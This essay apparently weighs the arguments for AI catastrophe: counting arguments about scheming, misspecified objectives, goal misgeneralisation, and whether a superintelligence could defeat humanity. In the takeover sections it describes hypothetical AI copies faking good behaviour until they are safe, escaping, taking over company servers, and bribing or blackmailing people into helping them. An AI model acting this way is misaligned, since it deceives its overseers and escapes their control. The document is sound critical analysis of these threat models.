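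In a passage from *Superintelligence* that Häggström quotes, Bostrom suggests turning almost all of the accessible universe into hedonium and keeping a small preserve for ourselves, such as the Milky Way. That would still leave a hundred billion galaxies for pleasure. But we could insist on a preserve only if we could choose the AI's values. Häggström points out that we would have no such choice if hedonistic utilitarianism is true and the Moral Realism Tall Order holds. The superintelligence would discover the moral truth, act on it, and turn us into hedonium along with everything else.

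## What optimisation and training would put at the top of an AI's ranking

If intelligence does not determine what an agent wants, we need another way to guess what a superintelligence would rank highest. One way is to count the goals it could have. There are a vast number, and very few involve happy people, so it seems that only luck or great skill would give us an agent with one of those few.

### Counting goals

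Suppose that an agent's ranking of a million possible outcomes is completely random, and that 100 of those outcomes are good for humans. The chance that a good outcome comes first is 100 in 1,000,000, or 1 in 10,000. The highest-ranked of the 100 would on average come in about 9,900th place, so the agent would prefer thousands of other outcomes to any that was good for humans.

These figures depend on how we divide up the outcomes, even if nothing about the agent changes. We could describe the good futures in more detail, counting two as different if people live in different cities or sing different songs. If each of the 100 good outcomes splits into 10,000 versions, there are a million good outcomes and 999,900 others, and the chance that a good one comes first is just over a half. If we instead sort all the outcomes into ten broad kinds by what takes up most of the world's resources, and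 "flourishing people" is one of the ten, the chance is 1 in 10.

*Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, compares the problem to Bertrand's paradox. Draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then draw a chord (a straight line between two points on the circle) at random. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle?

- If we choose the two endpoints at random, the answer is 1/3.
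- If we choose a random radius and a random point along it, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius, the answer is 1/2.
- If we choose a random point inside the circle and make it the chord's midpoint, the answer is 1/4.

All of these methods are "random", so the question has no answer until somebody specifies which one produced the chord. The post argues that we are in the same position with the goals of future AI systems, because we know too little about the process that will select them.

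The best-known attack on counting arguments is by Belrose and Pope (2024). *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* criticises a related argument about scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. The researcher Joe Carlsmith set out this argument in a report. A very wide range of goals would lead a system to scheme, whereas a system that behaves well for honest reasons needs a fairly specific goal. On this argument, there are "more" schemers, so training will probably produce one.

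Belrose and Pope answer with a parody. A research team trained a neural network to add four-digit numbers, using only 992 of the 100 million possible questions. Each question has 19,999 possible answers, so an astronomical number of functions get those 992 right, and almost all of them get most of the other questions wrong. If training picked one of these functions at random, the network would have almost no chance of learning to add, yet such networks do learn to answer questions that weren't in their training data.

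Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately produced bad networks, which got nearly everything right on the training data but did no better than chance on new data. These were usually close neighbours of the good networks that ordinary training finds. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts a network little by little to reduce its errors. Belrose and Pope conclude that it strongly favours some networks over others, in ways that counting networks can't reveal. They put the probability that future AI systems will spontaneously start scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less.

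Some commenters on the essay reply that Belrose and Pope counted the wrong things. Training selects the internal settings of a network, and many different settings can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a network has 1,000 bits of memory (the figures here are invented). Memorising the training answers takes 900 bits and leaves 100 free, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to do it. A general rule for addition takes 200 bits and leaves 800 free, so there are 2⁸⁰⁰ ways to do that. Far more settings implement the rule than the memorised answers, so counting settings correctly predicts that the network will learn to add. But counting settings also favours goals that are simple to write down, and there is no reason to expect the simplest goals to be humane. One commenter suggests "blackness" as a candidate for the simplest goal.

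Another reply is that training can correct a wrong rule for addition more reliably than a wrong goal, because the wrong rule produces wrong answers. A system that wanted something strange and understood that it was in training could still give all the right answers, leaving training nothing to correct. The reply applies only to a system already capable of such deception. The commenter who makes it accepts that if this kind of scheming is ruled out for other reasons, the counting argument provides negligible evidence of doom.

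I don't think either side can settle the matter by counting more carefully.

In the discussion under *Counting arguments in AI safety*, one commenter argues that friendly goals would be a tiny fraction of the total under almost any way of counting, unless somebody builds a lot of specific information into the count. The post's author replies that this is a counting argument about counting arguments, and adds that hardly any of the possible sets of DNA for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs. But legs are common, because natural selection favours them.

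The counting argument still supports a modest conclusion, that friendly goals are unlikely to turn up by accident. The post accepts that counting provides some evidence for this. But developers put a great deal of specific information into an AI, and most of it comes from people. Gyges's *Counting Arguments and AI* compares the argument to the creationist claim that proteins could not have evolved because so few of the possible ones work. Evolution didn't draw proteins at random, and developers don't draw minds at random either, since they start from human data and existing systems.

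The comparison is a little unfair. We know that evolution produced working proteins, because we are made of them, but nobody has yet seen training produce goals that stay humane in a superintelligence. Gyges also reads Yudkowsky and Soares as relying on a counting argument, and quotes a line from their book saying roughly that, of all the things an AI could create, people would not be its favourite. But Yudkowsky and Soares also have other arguments about how optimisation and training go wrong.

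### What the objective leaves out

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has pointed out that an AI's goals need not be random to cause problems. A system that optimises an objective covering only some of the things we care about will often push the others to extreme values, because doing so achieves slightly more of the objective. King Midas, for example, wished for everything he touched to turn to gold but did not exclude his food, so he could not eat.

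*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a version of this. In its model, a human cares about *L* attributes, and her utility *U* goes up with each of them. Resources are limited, so only combinations with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 are possible, where *s* is the state of the world and *C* also goes up with every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value. The human can't list everything she cares about, so she gives a robot an objective that depends on only *J* of the attributes, where *J* is less than *L*. The robot then increases this objective as far as it can.

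Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute that the objective omits will be at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could score higher by reducing it slightly and using the freed resources to increase an attribute that the objective includes, so the state would not be final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say this need not be a disaster. In one of their examples, the designers of a system that recommends content online care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best possible state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the system maximises only revenue plus engagement, and none of the four can go below zero, it ends with about 7 of each and none of the other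 two, for a total of about 14. That is well below 20, but it is still most of what the designers could have had.

For any level of utility, however low, the second theorem gives conditions under which the robot will eventually bring the human down to that level or below it, whichever attributes she put in the objective. The first condition is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. The second is that the states that are both possible and at least as good as the chosen level form a compact set. Roughly, this means that a large enough change to the world in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. Diminishing returns, together with some technical conditions, are enough to ensure compactness. Human pleasure seems able to fall a long way, since it can fall to nothing and then be replaced by suffering.

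The theorems assume that the robot never stops optimising and that nobody changes its objective. If either assumption is false, people can do much better. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the human gains if the robot leaves the omitted attributes as they are, though it is hard to build a robot that avoids affecting a long list of things nobody has told it about. She can also gain by regularly revising the objective to cover whatever she currently cares about most. This requires a robot that doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for her to react, and doesn't interfere with her revisions. People can hardly count on a superintelligence that is very good at getting its way to meet the last two conditions.

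Human employers have a similar problem, because no contract can mention everything. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) draws on economics and law to argue that gaps in an objective are fundamental and don't just result from poor engineering. An employee who finds a gap in her contract usually doesn't exploit it fully, because she considers what her community regards as wrong. The paper concludes that AI systems will need some way to do the same. Systems that could do so would no longer fit the model, in which the robot gives no weight to anything its objective omits.

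### Small weights and small errors

An AI that learned from people would probably give human pleasure some weight, though perhaps far too little. Suppose it cares about human pleasure a tenth as much as it cares about its own aim. It has 100 units of resources to divide between the two, giving *x* to its own aim and *y* to human pleasure.

If it maximises √*x* + 0.1√*y*, each extra unit spent on either purpose matters less than the one before. The best division has √*y* = 0.1√*x*, so *y* is 1% of *x*, and humans get about 1 unit. If it maximises *x* + 0.1*y*, returns don't diminish. Every unit it takes from humans gains it 1 and costs it 0.1, so it keeps taking until humans have nothing. Other weights give these results:

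| Weight on human pleasure | Units for humans, with square roots | Units for humans, without |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | Any division is equally good |
| 0.9 | 45 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a 2009 essay, Yudkowsky argued that human value is fragile, meaning that an agent with nearly all our values could still produce a future we would find worthless. His best-known example is an agent that lacks only our taste for novelty. It might work out the best possible day and then repeat it for ever. The last row of the table is the same kind of case, since an agent that puts zero weight on something provides none of it, whatever the shape of its preferences.

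Grace replies that this is an odd sense of "fragile". The argument shows that we can't safely remove a whole component of value, but a system that learns from a lot of data is more likely to get the components slightly wrong than to leave one out. By the same reasoning, human faces are fragile, because a face without a nose doesn't look right. But image generators trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose. Somebody writing down human values from memory might forget novelty, as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose, and the plan in 2009 was closer to writing values down from memory than to learning them from data.

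She adds that people's values also differ from one another, probably even after long reflection, so an AI whose values fell within the human range would be no worse for you, on average, than a future run by other people. She says she can't describe a slight difference from human values that would be catastrophic, and asks whether it would be a moral disaster if an AI valued satisfaction slightly more than it should, relative to joy.

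The table supports Grace's reply if returns diminish. Humans then lose only about 5 units out of 50 when the weight falls from 1 to 0.9. Without diminishing returns, they lose everything from the same error. Her reply therefore depends on the AI's preferences having diminishing returns, which is not true of an agent that simply adds up pleasure.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a different kind of small error that could be catastrophic. People often prefer one situation to another because of what it leads to. Someone comparing two videos of a robot might prefer the one where it picks up a key, because the key opens a door. A system that learns what is valuable from such choices could conclude that keys are valuable in themselves, and collect them without opening any doors. The paper constructs an example in which even a slight confusion of this sort leads to severe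 misalignment. The example shows that a system can be nearly right about values and still behave terribly, but not how common the problem would be in practice.

Another weakness of the analogy with faces is that an image generator produces typical faces, whereas an optimiser looks for whatever scores highest, which is often something odd. Belrose and Pope describe a hospital system that compares many possible plans for operations and picks the one that a trained classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. As the number of plans grows, they expect the system to choose something like having staff clean the operating room constantly and never perform any surgery. They use the example to argue that strong optimisation inside a system needn't lead to clever plots against people, which is reassuring, but such a system would still fail the patients who need surgery.

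### Whether slight concern would be enough

One unit in a hundred would be a lot, because the universe is very large. Even a billionth of the Sun's output is about 380,000 terawatts, roughly twice the sunlight that reaches the Earth. An agent with square-root preferences would let humans have a billionth of its resources if it gave them a weight of only about 0.00003. It seems quite possible that an AI which had learned from human writing would care about us at least that much, and then people could live very well on a share it considered tiny.

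Besides diminishing returns, this requires that people can use small amounts. Suppose humans need some minimum to survive, and anything less is wasted. In the example with 100 units, the square-root agent gives humans the minimum only if it is below about 4 units. If they need 10, sharing scores √90 + 0.1√10, or about 9.8, while keeping everything scores 10, so the agent lets humans die even though it cares about them. As with Shulman and Bostrom's compromise, the minimum matters less when there are more resources to divide.

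Yudkowsky and Soares mainly object to treating "human pleasure" as a single quantity that an AI could care about a little. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of their supplement, they consider an AI with millions or billions of preferences, one of which is for "free people getting what they want". They grant that it might devote a millionth or a billionth of the universe to this preference, but what people get would still depend on how the AI understands the phrase. It might grant every wish, including one for humanity's destruction. It might hold people for ever to the values of the 2020s, or count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes.

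They also expect an AI's preferences to interfere with one another. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might similarly want to make some changes first. So they don't regard partly human values as the same as fully human values given little weight. An AI that behaves well 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% good, since it might behave well now for many reasons, some of which won't apply once it can remake the world.

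This is a serious difficulty for anyone who hopes an AI would leave humans a small share of resources, but the examples again show only that there are many bad ways to understand "free people getting what they want". That is little evidence of how likely an AI is to adopt one of them. Current language models can already explain why a paradise for nematodes isn't what most people have in mind. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that an AI's understanding of our meaning doesn't determine what it wants. That is true, so the question is still whether training can make an AI want what we mean. They agree that developers needn't list every human value, because in principle developers could point an AI at whatever humans are trying to do, but they don't think anyone could do this reliably with present methods.

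### What training instils

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training an AI doesn't reliably give it the intended goal, because many other goals would lead to equally good behaviour in training.

One form of this failure is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays competent in new situations but uses its competence to pursue something its trainers did not intend. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play a video game in which it had to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand edge of the level. The agent learned to go right instead of to collect the coin, and nobody could have told the difference from its score during training.

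A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay finds this encouraging, because putting the coin in random places in a couple of percent of training episodes fixed the problem. A huge number of strange goals would also have fitted the new episodes, but the agent learned to go for the coin. The fix worked because the researchers knew which situation was missing from training and could add it safely. With a superintelligence, the most important missing situation is one in which it really could overpower its trainers, and they can't safely add that.

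Soares told Clearer Thinking that the book explains the problem by analogy with human evolution. Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves. If we think of it as a trainer, its only objective was reproduction, yet it did not produce creatures who care only about reproduction. *Thou Art Godshatter*, an earlier essay, describes such hypothetical creatures. They would not bother with sex that involved birth control, and they would stop eating sweets as soon as sweets harmed their chances of having descendants. People enjoy sex and sweets for their own sake, because in the past these went together with survival and having children.

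Contraception separated sex from reproduction. *Evolutionary Psychology* describes a man and a woman attracted to each other by features that once indicated fertility or an ability to provide for children. She plans to use birth control, and neither worries about defeating the purpose of their desires. In South Korea, women now have fewer than one child each on average. Similarly, an AI trained to please people might come to want something that went with pleasing people during training, and later find a way to get it without any people.

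*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that the book offers an extended metaphor instead of a theory that data could refute. The comparison between evolution and training is also imperfect. Evolution could change only people's genes, and people learn most of what they know after birth, whereas training directly adjusts the network whose behaviour is being evaluated. Developers can also notice a problem and retrain the system, which natural selection could not plan to do. And humans have done fairly well so far by evolution's standard of reproductive success, with eight billion of us alive.

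Belrose and Pope think this whole way of looking at goals is mistaken. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's point that natural selection can't distinguish a frog that aims at flies from one that aims at small black dots, as long as the dots in its pond are usually flies. They reply that the frog has no precise goal inside it to get right. Evolution only had to produce frogs that behave suitably in the situations they are likely to meet, and training only has to do the same for AI.

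That is reassuring only while the situations stay the same. If someone fills the pond with floating black beads, the difference between the two frogs starts to matter a great deal. Humans changed their own situation by inventing contraception, and a superintelligence would presumably change its situation much more. The comparison with evolution is weak evidence about how large the gap between training and goals will be, but it gives a real case of intelligent creatures learning what had shaped them and feeling no obligation to adopt its objective.

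The main reason for optimism is that AI systems learn from us. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, agrees with Yudkowsky that human values are too complicated to program. Someone choosing what to buy may consider price, safety, beauty, reliability and much else, without being able to list every consideration or say how much each counts. But language models don't need such a list, because they learn statistical patterns from text people have written. Heylighen argues that they absorb people's values this way, along with their knowledge. He also argues that they have no drive to survive or dominate, because they did not evolve to keep themselves alive and they take their goals from users' prompts.

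Heylighen goes further and claims that an intelligence without such values could not work. The real world offers far too many possible actions and consequences for any computer to evaluate, and values help an agent ignore nearly all of them. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models. An agent plausibly needs some values to know what to ignore, but it doesn't follow that they must be human ones, since a crab also ignores most of the world and its values aren't human.

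It is also uncertain whether a model that learns about human values from text will adopt them. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that it won't. They think that picking up preferences from whatever we hear about is probably a human quirk, perhaps connected with peer pressure and our tribal past. They add that an AI which did this indiscriminately would care roughly as much about Hell as about Heaven, unless something inclined it towards the things people speak of fondly. Human writing contains plenty of cruelty as well as kindness, but people generally write about cruelty with disapproval, and a model that learned to predict their judgements would learn the disapproval too.

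If Heylighen is right that models inherit many human values at once, the way they pursue those values may help us as much as the values themselves. He cites the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who held that achieving a goal means keeping many connected variables within acceptable limits rather than maximising one. Such an agent would not minimise human pleasure to gain slightly more of something else. But developers can train a model on human text and then train it further to maximise a single measure. Grace gives the example of an AI whose sole objective is to maximise a company's revenue. It might serve the company well for a time, then harm society once it had enough influence. Gyges, who thinks that fears of doom rest on bad mathematics, accepts that an AI whose training data and objective contain no human values would learn few of them.

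## Whether superior intelligence is enough to win against humans

An AI with strange goals is not much of a threat if it can't act on them. The competence premise is that a much more intelligent agent would get its way against human opposition, but intelligence is only one of the things that help to win a contest. Chess is a poor guide here because both players start with the same pieces, whereas an AI would start with no land, army or bank account, and would run on computers that belong to somebody else.

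### Where the advantage would come from

*Human ≠ AGI* (2020) lists Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence: one that thinks as people do but much faster, one made up of many minds working together, and one that can do things no human mind can. The first two need only more computing power, not a new kind of thinking, so they make the competence premise easier to believe.

Bostrom also considered what an AI would have to be good at to gain power over people who start with nearly everything. In *Superintelligence* he picks out six abilities, which Holden Karnofsky summarises in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. The AI could:

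- do AI research, and so build a still better AI
- make plans that people would not think of, and avoid any attempt at takeover that they could detect and stop
- manipulate people
- break into software all over the world
- develop weapons that are quick and cheap to build but can overpower human armies
- make a great deal of money, for itself or for human allies

An agent doesn't need all six at the start, because it can use one to make up for the lack of another. A good hacker can steal money, and someone with money can hire a chemist or rent a warehouse. AI research would be especially useful, since a better AI would be better at everything else on the list.

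How useful self-improvement would be to an AI depends on how quickly the improvements come. Suppose the first improvement takes a year and each one halves the time needed for the next. The second then takes six months and the third takes three. All the improvements arrive within two years, however many there are. If each improvement instead doubles the time needed for the next, the third arrives only after seven years. Grace points out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* that technology already helps people improve technology. To expect an intelligence explosion, we also need evidence that this feedback loop is fast.

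Thinking faster also helps less when a task takes time for other reasons. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes a system that takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though slow responses from the physical world or other software may hold it up. If waiting for tests and deliveries takes up a tenth of the time on a weapons project, an AI that did everything else instantly would finish ten times as fast, but if waiting takes up half the time, it would finish only twice as fast.

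### A population of copies

Karnofsky argues that AI systems could defeat humanity even if they never became more intelligent than people, because there could be so many of them. He supposes that each can do roughly what a person working from home on a computer can do.

Training an AI takes far more computation than running it. Karnofsky bases his figures on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and measures computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetical operations. He supposes that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ FLOP, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The computation that went into training would then be enough to run the system for

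10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

or about 300 million years. Nobody would run one copy for that long, but the developer could run 300 million copies for a year each.

Three hundred million copies would be more than 1,000 times the number of people who work at Google, more than 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. A full-time employee works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so that many copies running without a break would work as many hours as 1.3 billion employees. They could increase their number further by using their earnings to rent more computers, or by finding ways to run on less computation.

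These figures are guesses about a system nobody has built. Karnofsky assumes that running each copy takes a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate. Changing only that figure to hers lowers the number of copies to about 30 million, though he says that using all her central assumptions would give a higher number at a later date. Amodei expects millions of copies, based on the size of the computing clusters he thought companies would have by about 2027. But a million copies that each worked at 10 to 100 times human speed would do as much work as 10 to 100 million people, at least on tasks that only require thinking.

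Numbers help only if the copies act together. Three hundred million people rarely agree, but copies of one system may all have the same goals. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that if up to five companies each had up to three leading systems, in a million copies, there would be "basically 10 minds" deciding almost everything. This assumes that copies with the same goals would cooperate. They might not if each wanted something for itself, as Francis I of France and the Emperor Charles V each wanted Milan. Copies would also have the same weaknesses, so a trick that fooled one would probably fool the rest.

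Some people hope that if many companies and governments have their own AI systems, no single system could bring down civilisation. Karnofsky replies that this balance doesn't help if the systems all have goals that differ from ours and are willing to work together against us. He assumes this cooperation because he is only asking whether an attack could succeed. Anyone who uses his conclusion to predict a takeover also has to defend that assumption.

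Karnofsky expects that millions of AI systems without bodies, if they planned to rebel, would behave well until they had somewhere safe to run, because people could otherwise turn off their computers. People planning a revolution likewise mostly avoid isolated attacks that will fail. The AIs could bribe, trick or blackmail people into renting property and servers for them. They could also take over a company's servers while its staff saw only signs of profitable work. They could then expand until attacking them would bring unacceptable losses. Even if people created very few AI systems, a single one that escaped could rent computers and copy itself.

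Karnofsky admits that the details are speculative. His assumption that the copies are no cleverer than people also makes this part of the story harder to believe, because millions of conspirators would make the kinds of mistakes people make, and catching just one of them doing something that can't be explained away would be enough to expose the conspiracy.

### Apes and explorers

Introductions to AI risk often say that humans dominate other apes because we are more intelligent, and that something more intelligent than us would likewise dominate us. Grace thinks this misunderstands how humans became powerful. She imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average person in America today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power does come from intelligence, but almost all of that intelligence belonged to Alice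 and the people who lived between them, who shared what they learned.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich defends a similar view in *The Secret of Our Success*. He describes an experiment in which researchers gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged about two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space and quantity, but were much better at learning a solution by watching someone else. Small children are a poor guide to what adult brains can do, but in adults it is very hard to separate what their brains can do from what other people have taught them.

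Henrich also discusses explorers who died in places where local people lived well. In 1845 Sir John Franklin set out with two ships to find a sea route through the Canadian Arctic. Ice trapped the ships near King William Island, and all 129 men died, in a region where Inuit families had raised children for centuries. About half a century later, Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island, learned from the Inuit how to dress and how to drive dogs, and came home. Franklin's men were not stupid, but they lacked the Inuit's knowledge, and there were also too many of them for such a barren place to feed.

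In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills starved in central Australia while eating plenty of nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people prepared in a way that made it safe to eat. The explorers did not copy the whole method, and probably got too little vitamin B1 as a result. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

These cases count against the idea that a brilliant mind can work out everything it needs by itself. They are less reassuring about an AI that has read most of what people have written, since the instructions for preparing nardoo, for example, are now on the internet. Grace guesses that AI systems would be better than people at learning from humanity's stock of knowledge and at coordinating. But an AI might not be able to get all of this knowledge by reading. People pass some of it on through habits and customs, and some exists only in the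 design of things like factories, whose owners can use it without being able to explain it.

Shared knowledge also limits how much one clever agent can add. Grace points out that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, and that the famously brilliant John von Neumann didn't drastically shorten it by joining. She infers that a single AI somewhat smarter than any person might make a large difference to one project, but wouldn't outdo all human research. This objection doesn't defeat Karnofsky's argument, which involves 300 million copies, or 3,000 times as many workers as the Manhattan Project had. Grace also accepts that AI systems as capable together as a million human civilisations could probably take over the world. However, most people on the Manhattan Project were building and running industrial plants, which software can't do without robots or human help.

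### Small forces that defeated empires

In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Kokotajlo uses three cases from the early sixteenth century to dispute the common belief that an AI could take over only if it were stronger than the rest of the world combined.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and in two years he conquered the Aztec empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro arrived in the even larger Inca empire with 168 soldiers. He got close to the emperor by promising that he came in peace, then took him hostage and gave orders through him for months. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513, sometimes from enemies with more cannons than he had.

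Kokotajlo thinks that better technology was only part of the reason the conquistadors won. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a later talk, he says that Spanish guns took two minutes to reload, and that many Spaniards gave up their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. He doubts that 500 local warriors with all of Cortés's equipment and training could have conquered Mexico. He guesses that the Europeans were also better at strategy and diplomacy, because they had done similar things before. Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had been seizing ports around Africa for decades.

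Readers, including Matthew Barnett, objected that the main cause was disease. Smallpox reached the Incas before Pizarro did and killed the emperor and his successor, which led to the civil war that Pizarro exploited. It also wrecked the Aztec chain of command before the final siege. In Africa, where people were already immune to these diseases, Europeans could not conquer most of the continent until the late nineteenth century, when they also had quinine against malaria.

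Kokotajlo responded by limiting his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption, at least", but he dropped that qualification after reading three history books. Afonso is his best example, since neither plague nor civil war helped him, though he wanted only ports, not empires. In Mexico and Peru, it is harder to rule out disease as an explanation. An empire of millions that loses nine people in ten still greatly outnumbers 500 soldiers, but the survivors may be unable to fight as an army if most of their commanders are dead.

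Native allies were at least as important. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, or at least 80 for every Spaniard. One commenter on Kokotajlo's talk cites the historian Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* and points out that the peoples of Mexico were often enemies and were looking for allies themselves. Some of them may well have thought they were using the Spaniards. The commenter adds that the Spaniards at first ruled through local elites and existing tribute systems, and took an extremely long time to establish direct control. The last native rebellion in Mexico ended in 1933.

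We should also be careful with stories of European cunning, because Europeans wrote many of them. Gardiner says in *The Aztec Empire* that Spanish accounts presented the conquest as a just war and the native population as childlike.

Kokotajlo can accept most of what the critics say about allies. He describes a military takeover as persuading people to obey you, with each victory bringing new allies for the next battle. An AI might similarly begin as an adviser to one side in a human conflict and end up in charge of the winning side.

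But there is no reason to think that the Spaniards were more intelligent than the Aztecs. They had different knowledge and weapons, they carried diseases, and their opponents were divided. The conquests are therefore evidence that a small force can defeat a large one, not that the more intelligent side wins. Kokotajlo applies them to AI by suggesting that an advantage in intelligence might bring the same benefits as an advantage in experience. This is plausible for some skills, but an AI would have no previous takeovers to learn from. He also says that roughly six to twelve other parties wandered the Americas, found little, and died of starvation or similar causes.

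### Starting with almost nothing

Grace doesn't see why intelligence should eventually outweigh money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for being trustworthy. Elephants are more intelligent than gnats but don't rule them. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is a fairly modest reward. She thinks the gap between ordinary and excellent human performance is often large, for example in chess, so she doesn't accept the objection that people are too similar in ability for the income comparison to be informative.

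A simple formula, which is only an illustration, shows what the objection amounts to. Let *x* be the AI's resources and *y* the resources of the humans who oppose it, and let *a* be the AI's advantage per unit of resource. Suppose that

chance of winning = *ax* ÷ (*ax* + *y*).

If humans have 1,000 times the AI's resources and the AI uses each unit ten times as well as they do, its chance of winning is 10 in 1,010, or about 1%. It would need to use each unit 1,000 times as well to have even odds.

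| AI's advantage per unit (*a*) | Humans have 1,000 times its resources | Humans have 100 times | Humans have 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 10 | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 100 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 91% | 99% |

Under this formula, collecting ten times the resources helps an AI as much as becoming ten times better at using them. Persuading people to change sides, which is roughly how Cortés won, helps even more because it also weakens the opposition. Suppose the AI has 1 unit of resources, the humans have 1,000, and *a* is only 2. The AI's chance of winning is about 0.2%. If people with 400 of those units join it, its chance rises to 802 in 1,402, or 57%.

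No single number could describe an AI's advantage in a real contest, because the advantage would be much greater at writing computer viruses than at moving steel. The formula also assumes that all the humans know they are in a contest, but an AI that kept its plans secret might face very little opposition until late. The formula doesn't cover whether an AI would choose to fight at given odds.

An AI's ability to collect resources depends partly on what people let it have. Grace expects that AI systems will mostly sell their work and their owners will receive the income. AI systems might not be able to own property or vote, and employers have reason to prefer other workers when they can't tell what an AI wants. These obstacles would hinder an AI that followed the rules more than one willing to steal or use a human as a front, which is why Karnofsky gives so much attention to human allies.

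People mostly keep corporations under control, although Grace thinks the argument for catastrophe seems to apply to them too. Perhaps people can control corporations because they consist of humans, or aren't smart or coherent enough to be more dangerous. Grace replies that the argument about AI should then mention these differences.

The first difference seems important. If a corporation's directors decided to poison a city, they would need employees to carry it out, and some would refuse or call the police. Copies of a single AI might not have this problem. But as long as they needed people to run power stations and make computer chips, they would face some of the same restraints as a corporation.

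### People with tools

Grace also argues against comparing advanced AI with unaided humans, since people will have whatever AI tools exist at the time. An AI agent that made pictures would seem extremely fast next to an artist of 2015, but it might be hardly any faster than an artist of late 2022 with an image generator. If tools keep improving along with agents, people may never be far behind the agents.

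Agents would still have some advantages. An agent can take the final goal into account at every step, while a tool does its own part of the job without reference to that goal. An agent also uses its abilities more smoothly, which Grace compares to doing sums in your head instead of getting out a calculator. This helps in a supermarket, but it makes little difference to a large financial decision, when there is plenty of time to find the calculator.

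*On Controllability of AI* (2020) is more pessimistic about such partnerships, arguing that as AI improves and human brains stay the same, the person will become "nothing but a bottleneck in the combined system". Both views could be right about different tasks. A government can spend a week consulting its AI tools before it signs a treaty, but an attack on a computer network may be over before anyone has read the first warning. Tools are also useful only if people can trust them. Karnofsky considers a case in which most of the AI systems people turn to for help are working against humans, and then relying on tools would make things worse.

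There may also be limits to how much better than humans anything can be, which Grace calls a question of "headroom". A superintelligence can't beat a careful player at tic-tac-toe. It also couldn't design a fork that was twice as good, because most of a fork's value comes from having prongs on a handle. Other tasks have a limit because they are too hard. The weather is chaotic, so AI probably can't forecast it much further ahead than people can. Grace guesses that there is a lot of headroom in the areas that matter, but she doesn't think this is obvious. In any case, an AI could be far from perfect and still win a contest, because it only needs to be better than its opponents.

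The technology writer Kevin Kelly has a more basic objection, that intelligence has many dimensions and so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. This does little to weaken the competence premise because, as *Human ≠ AGI* points out, an AI could be dangerous if it were superior in just a few strategic domains. Kelly also objects that intelligence is only one factor in progress, which is closer to the view of the best-known recent critics of the premise.

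### Capability and power

Those critics are the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In a passage from *AI as Normal Technology* quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they call "intelligence" a slippery concept and divide it into capability and power. Capability is what a system can do when given a task, and power is its ability to change the world around it. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, defines power as roughly anything, such as money, that helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of goals. On either definition, a system can be very capable but have very little power. For example, an AI might design an excellent bridge, but the bridge won't exist unless somebody provides the land and steel.

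In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that many of the limits on an AI's power are outside the AI, and should be. An AI can't remove those limits by improving its own design, so they don't expect self-improvement to lead to superintelligence. Narayanan divides how a technology affects society into four stages: researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, individuals start to use the products, and then organisations and laws adapt.

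Each stage takes time. An AI that passes the bar exam can't replace a lawyer on that basis, because answering exam questions isn't a lawyer's job. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not replacing it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to stay in control, and more and more human work to consist of directing AI. They also think people can keep AI under control without first giving it the right goals, and that doing so doesn't seem particularly hard.

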